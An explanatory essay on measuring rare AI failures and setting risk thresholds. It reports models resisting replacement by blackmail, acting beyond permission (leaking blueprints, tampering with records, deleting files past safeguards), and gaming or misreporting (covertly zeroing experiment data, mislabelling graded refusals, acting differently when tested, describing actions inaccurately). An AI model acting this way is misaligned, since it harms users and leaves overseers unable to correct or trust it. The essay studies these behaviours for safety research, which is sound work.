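The method that worked best requires training on examples of the rare behaviour, which are hard to find. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, a million answers contain about ten examples, and the developer could estimate the rate to within about a third by counting them. Training on those examples is still useful for producing more, but it does not remove the need for a large sample.

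These results weaken the case for steering as a general solution, but they don't contradict the findings of Angell and colleagues. Their proposals targeted refusals and a few well-studied traits, for which researchers already know how to find a good steering direction. In PosteriorBench, how well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity. Blending the steered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues did, also improved the worst samplers considerably.

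### Access, reach and checks

The methods differ in what the tester needs and in how far anyone has confirmed their results:

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rates estimated | Behaviours tested | Check against brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Anthropic) | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Worst of 90,000 prompts, from tests of 100 to 1,000 | Dangerous information; misaligned multiple-choice answers | Yes, over the tested range |
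| Importance sampling by steering (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 with a check; far lower without | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | Yes, with 10,000 answers per prompt |
| Importance sampling by adjusting weights (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights | 1 in a billion | Simple properties of text, such as a given token | Yes, with independent reference values |
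| Stages (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers only | About 2 in 10,000 | Overlong and repetitive answers | In four configurations |
| Activations (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Weights and activations | 1 in a billion | A single next token | Yes, but noisy for the rarest tokens |

An outsider who can only send prompts and read answers could use RARETRAP or extrapolation, but extrapolation without token probabilities requires sampling each prompt many times. The companies that train the largest models have the weights and could use any of the methods.

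The rates of 1 in a billion all come from events that a computer can recognise instantly and that small models can generate by the billion. For harmful answers, which need a slower and less reliable grader, estimates have been confirmed only down to about 1 in 10,000. So nobody has shown that these methods are accurate enough to support a developer's claim that an agent sabotages its user once in 100 million runs.

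When failures are too rare to count, the best available check on an estimate is to compare methods that tend to err in different directions. Importance sampling usually underestimates the failure rate when its proposal distribution misses a kind of failure, whereas Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate rates in Wu and Hilton's test. If two such estimates for the same behaviour differ by a factor of three, there is some reason to trust them, but if they differ by a factor of 10,000, a developer should not publish either one alone.

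## What does a failure found by deliberate search show?

When a failure is too rare to turn up in ordinary use, researchers can build a situation that seems likely to provoke it and revise that situation until a model misbehaves. Developers call this *red-teaming*. Readers may take the resulting transcript to support any of three claims, which need very different evidence: that the model can behave this way, that it does so under the conditions of the test, or that it does so often in actual use.

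One transcript is enough to show that a model can do something, but only if the record is complete. According to a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the plan came from GPT-4.

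To show that a particular condition causes a failure, researchers have to run the scenario many times, both with that condition and without it. If a model blackmails someone in 80 of 100 runs when it faces a threat and in none when it doesn't, the threat makes blackmail more likely in that scenario.

A claim about actual use also requires knowing how often such conditions arise. Running a scenario 100 times estimates the elicitation probability of one situation, which the researchers chose because that probability was high. It doesn't show how often the situation occurs in use. If the elicitation probability is 96 per cent, a situation that arises in 1 of 100 million tasks adds about one failure per 100 million tasks, while one that arises in 1 of 10,000 adds about 9,600.

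### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind, called *agentic misalignment*, in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, the email agent that can blackmail an executive over his affair. Other researchers later ran the same scenario on Ministral and Gemma. In the main version, Alex is told to serve American interests, but the company is adopting a more global outlook, and the executive plans to replace Alex with a system that shares it. The instructions don't mention blackmail.

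The researchers then separated the two pressures. In one variant, Alex had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities. In a different scenario, Alex's job was secure but its goal conflicted with the company's, and a supposed competitor asked it for confidential blueprints. These are some of the results, in runs out of 100:

| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with conflict only |
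|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. The pressures therefore do cause the behaviour in these scenarios, and the models don't blackmail people merely because they have come across a secret. (With 100 runs per model, the controls could still miss a rate of up to about 3 per cent.)

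The table also shows that one scenario reveals little about which model is worse. Qwen3 blackmailed the executive about a tenth as often as Claude Opus 4 but leaked the blueprints more often.

Anthropic deliberately left Alex few alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the people next in line for his job agreed with him. The researchers kept revising the prompts to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, misbehave more. The 96 per cent rate for Opus 4 is therefore partly a result of that search. The high rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini are better evidence that the problem is general, because the researchers had not tuned the scenario to those models.

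Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Its rate of leaking under both pressures fell from 96 to 75 per cent.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide before acting whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it judged the situation a test in 64.8 per cent and real in 21.4 per cent, and reached no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it judged real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those it judged a test. If Opus 4's written verdicts reflect how it actually classified the runs, tests may understate how often it would misbehave in real use.

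But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. Whatever led the model to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The question also seems to have changed the model's behaviour. Even if it had blackmailed the executive in every run where it gave no verdict, its overall rate would have been 30 per cent, far below its rates when it wasn't asked.

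### Later models and new scenarios

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. How much that improvement means depends on how a model achieved it.

In a technical post also called *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 per cent to only 15 per cent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user about the user's own ethical dilemma worked as well as training on a much larger set of scenarios that imitated the tests. The model trained on these conversations also behaved better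 in a broader assessment.

Among released models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its low blackmail rate was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of evaluation awareness, the rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the scenario, since it has become famous.

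Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore needed new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they searched for them using an AI auditor that plays the people and systems around the model. For three of the four kinds of failure they found, they then ran a fixed scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes.

In one of these scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent and objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. In the run described in detail, it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but had no effect. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though most sometimes did so openly.

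In another scenario, the founder of a failing company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. In some runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop, after he had told it to stop.

After Claude Opus 4.5 failed to send confidential safety results outside a simulated Anthropic, it gave a frightened employee the evidence and helped her word a message to outsiders. Lynch and colleagues saw the same pattern in a few runs of other models. They had no reliable automatic way to recognise such coaching, because each step can look reasonable, so its frequency is unknown even in this scenario.

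The remaining case is closer to a controlled experiment. Models acting as graders judged whether another model had obeyed its operator in 18 transcripts. In every transcript, the model being graded had refused for ethical reasons. When told in the prompt that developers would use "non-compliant" labels to discourage similar behaviour, Opus 4.8 wrongly labelled the refusals as compliant in 74.4 per cent of 90 attempts. When told that developers would use "compliant" labels this way instead, its error rate was 3.3 per cent. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. This also matters for measured failure rates, because a grader's errors may depend on what it expects to happen to its labels.

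Lynch and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank models, because they developed each scenario on a few models and a different version might have affected other models more. Twenty runs are also very few, so a model that never failed in them could still fail about 14 per cent of the time.

### Lessons from talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI argue that research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, repeats the mistakes of the 1960s and 1970s, when several researchers believed they were teaching apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which seemed remarkably inventive, but nobody had worked out how often apes would produce apt combinations by chance. Herbert Terrace analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

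One objection is that the field relies on anecdotes. A few vivid transcripts can spread widely without any figure for how often the behaviour occurred, and the original report's cautions tend to get lost.

They also find that many studies lack a hypothesis and a suitable control. Showing that a model sometimes behaves imperfectly proves little, because a system with random outputs will sometimes make mistakes. One study of chess, for instance, counted unexpected moves as cheating, though they might have been bad moves. A model that receives two conflicting instructions may also waver between them. If one instruction is to finish a task at all costs and the other is to shut down, wavering looks like resistance to shutdown, but the same behaviour would cause no concern if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend.

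A related complaint is that researchers haven't settled how to distinguish scheming from following instructions. Without that distinction, words such as "pretending" and "willing" make the results sound more conclusive than they are. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose readiness to betray friends on stage doesn't show how he treats his own friends.

Some of these criticisms apply to the blackmail study more than others. It reported rates and had control conditions. In its most extreme scenario, where a model could cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die, Anthropic excluded models that cancelled more than 1 per cent of alerts when the scenario gave them no motive to, since they might have misunderstood the task. The criticism that the scenarios are contrived is harder to answer. The controls show that a conflict or threat affects what models do once the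 researchers have closed off the alternatives, but not what a model would do if it could ask someone.

### When one event could be grave

One reply is that researchers who find a dangerous behaviour don't need to know how common it is. A single case of blackmail refutes the claim that safety training reliably prevents it. Researchers who showed a model concealing insider trading from its manager described their result as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how likely the behaviour was in practice.

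Summerfield and colleagues answer that even worst-case research must show that its results are repeatable. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would show which. They warn that accepting weaker evidence because the stakes are high encourages bias and damages the field's credibility. They reply to the objection that capability alone is dangerous by arguing that a fully compliant model poses a different order of risk, since people can tell it what to do.

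That last reply is hard to apply to Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed the executive in 37 of 100 runs even when it was instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage. But it was also instructed to pursue American interests, so a critic could again say that it was alternating between two conflicting instructions.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate what to believe from what to do, because a firm can pay for a safeguard against sabotage without believing that its agent is a schemer. Suppose a human check on the agent's irreversible actions would cost $10,000 a year and reliably prevent sabotage, which would cost $50 million. The check is worth its price if the yearly chance of sabotage is above 1 in 5,000. A transcript of sabotage is a good reason not to assume that the chance is zero, though it doesn't show that the chance is that high.

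This argument works only if the situation in the transcript could plausibly arise. Nearly any model will misbehave under some prompt, so showing that a model fails in a bizarre situation gives the firm little reason to spend anything.

### Varying one condition at a time

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) responded to the criticism with a larger experiment, also at AISI. They registered their questions in advance and measured how changes in a situation affect *unsanctioned behaviour*, meaning actions that violate norms or people's intentions. They avoided the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model's values are to blame.

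They built 11 environments. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. Across these environments they varied 12 factors:

- Six were *strategic*, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing goals of its own. They included a conflict of goals, a threat to the model, human oversight, and whether the unsanctioned action would work.
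- Six were *non-strategic*, such as the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently.

The researchers set the factors at random and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)).

Here b is a baseline for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of one factor's current setting. The Bayesian method starts with almost no assumptions about the effects and uses the runs to narrow the range of plausible values for each effect.

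The effects multiply the *odds*, the probability that the action occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a factor multiplies the odds by 1.5, it raises a rate of 2 per cent to about 3, and a rate of 50 per cent to 60. The researchers can therefore compare effects in environments with very different base rates. But the formula treats each factor's effect as separate, so it can't properly represent a threat that matters only when there is also a conflict of goals.

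To compare the two groups, they fitted the formula with the strategic factors alone, the non-strategic factors alone, and all 12. Let S, N and T be how much each version improves on a formula with no factors, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. The strategic share is

(S − N + T) ÷ 2T.

If S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the share is 55 per cent. Across the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors contributed slightly over half on average, and between 30 and 70 per cent for most. There was no clear overall trend with capability, though more capable models seemed somewhat more sensitive to goal conflicts.

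The even split is not very meaningful, because a different choice of factors might have produced a different split, as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges. The individual factors are more informative. Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict with it, each changed the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything had only a small effect, which is some evidence against the idea that the models were calculating consequences. But the models may not have noticed whether it would, since the scenarios tended to convey this more subtly than they conveyed a conflict.

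Järviniemi and colleagues also addressed a statistical error that can arise when searching for failures. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, and the model's true failure rate is 5 per cent in all of them, with or without the threat. If the researcher runs each version 20 times, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one version will have an observed failure rate of 15 per cent or more. If the researcher then removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall towards 5 per cent, and the threat will seem to have caused failures that were due to chance.

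This was a real danger, because the first versions of their environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. When revising them, the researchers tested each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors to avoid favouring one combination. This makes comparisons between factors more reliable, but the researchers still adjusted the environments to provoke failures. Claude Opus 4.5 acted without sanction in 14 per cent of runs in one environment, 6 per cent in another and none in the other nine, so its average depends mainly on which environments the researchers included.

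The reasons for the behaviour also remain uncertain. In one environment, recent Claude models often failed to send a time-sensitive email when goals conflicted. The grader counted this as unsanctioned, but the models had often asked the user for clarification, which may be sensible. The study therefore addresses the complaint about missing controls much better than the one about missing theory, as its authors largely concede.

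Researchers can also test models on thousands of scenarios, which makes it less likely that one odd prompt explains the result. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used 5,874 scenarios about cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, and AI systems that spread themselves. It gave models simulated versions of dangerous tools and applied pressures such as scarce resources. Under pressure, models often chose the dangerous tools. However, the average result still depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote, and adding more of them doesn't make the mix resemble actual use.

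### Incidents that users report

Incident collections draw their cases from actual use. In one example from Lynch and colleagues, a volunteer rejected an autonomous coding agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A case like this shows that such behaviour can occur without a researcher designing the situation.

Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so they tend to miss technical failures in which nobody gets hurt. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which users shared their exchanges with AI systems. From more than 183,420 transcripts, they identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. In some of these, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and important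 files were lost. Such cases avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, and researchers can use them to form hypotheses to test.

Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38 per cent, but this is not a failure rate. The researchers had searched for words associated with scheming, so the transcripts were never a sample of ordinary use. The number of incidents in a collection is roughly

uses × rate × share of incidents that reach the collection.

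If there were 1 billion uses in those six months and 1 in 1,000 incidents reached the collection, the rate would be about 70 per 100,000. If there were 10 billion uses and 1 in 10 incidents reached it, the rate would be 0.07 per 100,000. The collection can't include incidents that nobody noticed, which is a serious gap when the behaviour is covert.

A trend in the counts is also hard to interpret. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the topic may not explain the whole rise. But if people also gave agents 2.9 times as much work, the two increases together would account for it (1.7 × 2.9 is about 4.9) without any change in how the models behave.

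### Using a scenario's rate

A scenario's failure rate is most useful for comparisons within that scenario. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent with a direct instruction, which shows that the instruction helps but that a company shouldn't rely on it alone. A developer can also rerun a scenario on each new version of a model to see whether an old fault has returned. The developer should keep some variants of the scenario out of training and check whether the model can tell it is being tested. Otherwise, the rate may fall because the model has learned the test.

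The rate can also help forecast failures if someone has separately estimated how often the situation arises. Suppose a firm's agents do 2 million tasks a year and, in 50 of them, an agent reads about its own replacement and has some means of preventing it. At a rate of 96 per cent, the firm would expect 48 failures a year. But that rate comes from a scenario without acceptable alternatives, and the firm's agents can usually write to a manager. A better estimate would come from repeating the test with the firm's own instructions, tools and typical emails, and with those alternatives available. If the rate fell to 2 per cent, the firm would expect about one failure a year, which could still justify having a person approve what the agents do in those 50 tasks.

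## Should a rate be judged against a fixed threshold?

A firm that expects one act of sabotage a year from its agents still has to decide whether one is too many. It can do so by setting a fixed threshold, which doesn't depend on how other systems perform. The usual starting point is the amount of harm that people will tolerate:

permitted rate = tolerable events per year ÷ occasions per year.

Suppose a service handles 1 billion messages a day, and a regulator will tolerate one severe event a year. That is 365 billion messages a year, so the permitted rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² per message. By the rule of three, showing that the service meets this rate using only samples with no severe events would take about 1.1 trillion messages, or three years of traffic. A smaller service would also need three years, because its permitted rate would be proportionally higher. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 about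 seven months after GPT-5, so developers would probably have replaced the model long before the test ended.

The permitted rate also depends on whose risk the limit covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. For a service with 800 million users, this limit would allow 800 deaths a year. Regulators therefore often set separate *societal* limits for single events that kill many people.

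### Why set a limit in advance?

A fixed threshold doesn't loosen when everyone performs badly. If most services had ten severe events a year, a service with nine would compare well with its rivals but still be far above a limit of one.

Companies also have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have seen the estimate. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set beforehand prevents this. Such a limit also makes it easier to treat different dangers consistently. A developer that sets separate safety rules for cyberattacks and biological weapons might accept a hundred times more expected harm from one than from the other without having decided to. If both limits use the same unit, such as expected deaths per year, the discrepancy is obvious. A regulator that limits the risk can also let companies find the cheapest way to meet the limit.

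Showing that a service exceeds a limit also takes much less time than showing that it meets one. If severe events are independent and occur once a year on average, the chance of two or more in the first month is only 0.3 per cent. Two in that month would be a strong reason to withdraw the model, but a month without any would be little evidence that the service meets the limit.

Whoever sets the limit must also specify which estimate to compare with it. After 1 billion messages without a failure, the observed failure rate is zero, which meets any limit. The upper bound from the rule of three is 3 in a billion, over 1,000 times the permitted rate in the example. A company free to choose the estimate could pass by reporting zero, an example of the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about.

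### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

In the United States, the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Many industries set two such limits and require operators to make any risk between them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, if an AI service in this middle range had one severe event a year, costing $50 million, a filter that halved the rate would save $25 million a year. The service would have to install the filter if it cost $2 million a year, and probably even at $30 million, but not at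 $5 billion.

To show that an aircraft meets the limit, engineers divide it into parts, measure or model how often each part fails, and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures would occur. For example, if a system needs only one of its two power supplies, and each fails in 1 of 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided the failures are independent. Engineers can measure the failure rate of each supply, but they can't test an aircraft for the billions of hours it would take to observe a double failure.

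A threshold also needs a clearly defined scope. The American space industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. It later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. A regulator that limited "severe events" caused by an AI service would likewise have to say whether fraud, cyberattacks and weapons count separately, and what period the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit covering harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

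A fixed limit can still be arbitrary. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability considered unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 under one British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. This 100,000-fold gap is hard to explain by the difference in activities alone.

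### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly increase in the probability of a successful biological attack. Experts estimate a 1 in 50 chance each year that a hostile group will try to use the model for one, and a 1 in 10 chance that such a group will get past the safeguards. If x is how much the model's help raises the group's chance of success, then

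1/50 × 1/10 × x = 1/10,000,

so x can be at most 5 percentage points. The developer then has to find out which test results correspond to that much help, and add safeguards before a model reaches them.

The weakness of a fixed threshold is that it depends on unreliable risk estimates. Past incidents provide little data, and the available information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about hostile groups. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, can reduce this problem. Koessler and colleagues concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve.

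*Probabilistic risk assessment*, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate risks from chains of events, may make the estimates more systematic. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposed a version in which assessors trace pathways from a system's features to harm in society and write down their assumptions. They then place each harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

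Wide bands are appropriate when evidence is scarce, but they make it harder to tell whether a risk exceeds a limit. If assessors know the probabilities of three steps only to within a factor of ten either way, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Assessors can also divide a power grid into parts to estimate its risk, but this doesn't work well for a neural network, which has no separate components with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

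The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turned some of these ideas into commitments. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow it to comply with the AI Act. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and can also use propensities and risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin, for example because tests may have missed some of a model's capabilities, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

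The Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but "moderate" is an acceptable estimate. A developer can therefore comply without setting a permitted rate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance and can't adjust the level just before a release.

Some legal limits don't depend on a rate. With some exceptions, the AI Act bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, however rarely a particular system would cause harm. Gasiola and colleagues describe the Act as taking a "severity-first" approach, in which regulators consider how bad a harm would be before asking how likely it is. Under this approach, a tiny probability can't make a grave harm look minor, as it can in a calculation of expected harm. However, regulators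 can't use it to decide how many failures to allow in a service that is legal and useful.

### What developers have committed to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published safety policies of 12 developers with established practice in risk management. None stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Several described the harms they wanted to prevent:

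| Developer | Harm or capability described | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of attack | Not stated |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | Not stated |
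| Google DeepMind | Capabilities that bring a "heightened risk of severe harm" | Not stated |

OpenAI had one unusually precise capability threshold, for AI that improves itself. A model would meet it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. People can check this number, but it measures the speed of progress, not how often a model does something dangerous. Stelling and colleagues scored every developer at 10 per cent or less for measurable limits on safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

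These policies date from 2025 and developers revise them, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still found that developers' criteria for accepting risk were mostly capability thresholds. These are useful for catastrophes that require great skill, because a model that can't help design a weapon won't do so in any task. They are much less useful for failures that require little skill, because a model can be below every capability threshold and still delete a customer's records in 1 of 1,000 tasks.

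Some of the policies also allowed a developer to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them, so the limits in those policies were not fully fixed.

### Rates that testing can't confirm

The main objection to very strict limits is that they are hard to verify by watching a system run without failing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no useful information about a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. Failure-free operation can therefore support confidence for about as long as it has already lasted, but a limit of one failure in a billion hours requires confidence over a far longer period.

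Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write separate versions and multiplying their failure rates. Experiments had shown that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and testing whether the versions are independent enough would be as hard as testing the whole system.

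Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the argument to self-driving cars. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A company's self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

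Developers can test chatbots faster than cars because they can run many copies at once, but at a tenth of a cent per answer, 1.1 trillion answers would still cost $1.1 billion. Long agent tasks cost far more than short answers. The developer would also need a trillion realistic prompts, and a grader that wrongly flagged 1 in a million harmless answers would produce 1.1 million false alarms.

Strict limits may still be right despite this objection. One severe event a year may be the most that society should tolerate, whether or not anyone can measure the rate. But tests that found no failures aren't enough on their own to show that a system meets such a limit.

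### Other evidence that a limit is met

Engineers can supplement tests with evidence about a system's structure. Suppose the service in the example can cause a severe event only when three things happen together:

- The model has access to an irreversible action. Logs show that this is true for 1 in 10,000 messages.
- It attempts something dangerous. In 300,000 tests with such access, it never has, so the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000.
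- A separate check misses the attempt. The check has caught all of 3,000 staged attempts, so it probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Multiplying these gives a rate of 1 in a trillion, which is within the permitted 2.7 in a trillion. The developer needed about 300,000 tests instead of a trillion.

But the calculation holds only if the check works as well on real attempts as on staged ones. If the situations that cause the model to make an attempt also make the check less reliable, so that it misses 1 in 10 real attempts, the rate rises to 100 in a trillion. Butler and Finelli described this problem, which is particularly serious if the check is another copy of the same model. A physical restriction, such as having no connection to the outside world, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the model.

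Reliability researchers have also developed cautious methods for combining structural evidence with tests, known as *conservative Bayesian inference*. Suppose the evidence makes engineers 90 per cent confident that the severe failure is impossible, and they assume the worst about the remaining 10 per cent. After n messages without a failure, the worst case is a failure rate of about 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would do less harm. The probability that the next message causes a failure is then at most about 0.04/n. After about 14 billion messages without a failure, or two weeks of the service's traffic, the expected number of severe failures over the next year is at most one.

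Two weeks is a great improvement on three years, but the result is weaker than it sounds. In the worst case, an average of one event means a 96 per cent chance of no events and a 4 per cent chance of about 26. The result also depends entirely on the 90 per cent figure, which is a judgement about the system that two weeks of clean traffic can't establish. For a neural network, it is hard to say what evidence would justify that judgement.

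A developer can also limit the damage while it gathers evidence. Signatories to the EU Code can restrict a model to vetted users and expand access gradually as they monitor it. If a model fails once in 10 million messages, a service with 1 million messages a day has a failure about every ten days, and one with 1 billion has 100 a day. Starting small gives the developer time to stop after the first failure.

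However, gradual release does not lower the underlying rate. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, a developer that has seen no failures and then doubles the total number of messages has about an even chance of seeing the first failure among the new messages. This may be acceptable if people notice the failure quickly and can repair the damage, but not if a single failure would be catastrophic. Gradual release may also give false reassurance if the vetted users never create the situations that cause failures.

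### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users.

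The decision suggests that a company's own standard can stop a release, even just before its annual developer conference. But the press reports don't give the standard. According to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Astra performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify. Readers can't tell whether Astra exceeded a fixed limit, did too badly compared with the earlier model, or failed some broader judgement. Jain also spoke of "a trade-off" in safety and alignment, which might mean that OpenAI weighed several considerations rather than applying a strict limit.

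The difference will matter for the next model. Suppose Astra exceeded its permissions in 3 of 1,000 tasks, and OpenAI later releases a model that does so in 2 of 1,000. If the limit was 2.5 per 1,000 all along, the new model has passed the test that Astra failed. If the limit was 1 per 1,000 and OpenAI raised it, OpenAI has lowered its standard. In both cases, OpenAI could truthfully announce that the new model was within the limit, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. They also can't learn much about how strict the limit is from one refusal to release a model, because they don't know how narrowly earlier models passed.

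If the threshold were public, anyone could notice when it changed and ask why. OpenAI would also have to publish the tasks, the unit and the definition of exceeding permission, since it could otherwise keep the same number and change what it counts. But if everything were public, a developer could train a model to pass those particular tests. To avoid this, the developer could publish the threshold and the method while an outside evaluator kept the test cases secret.

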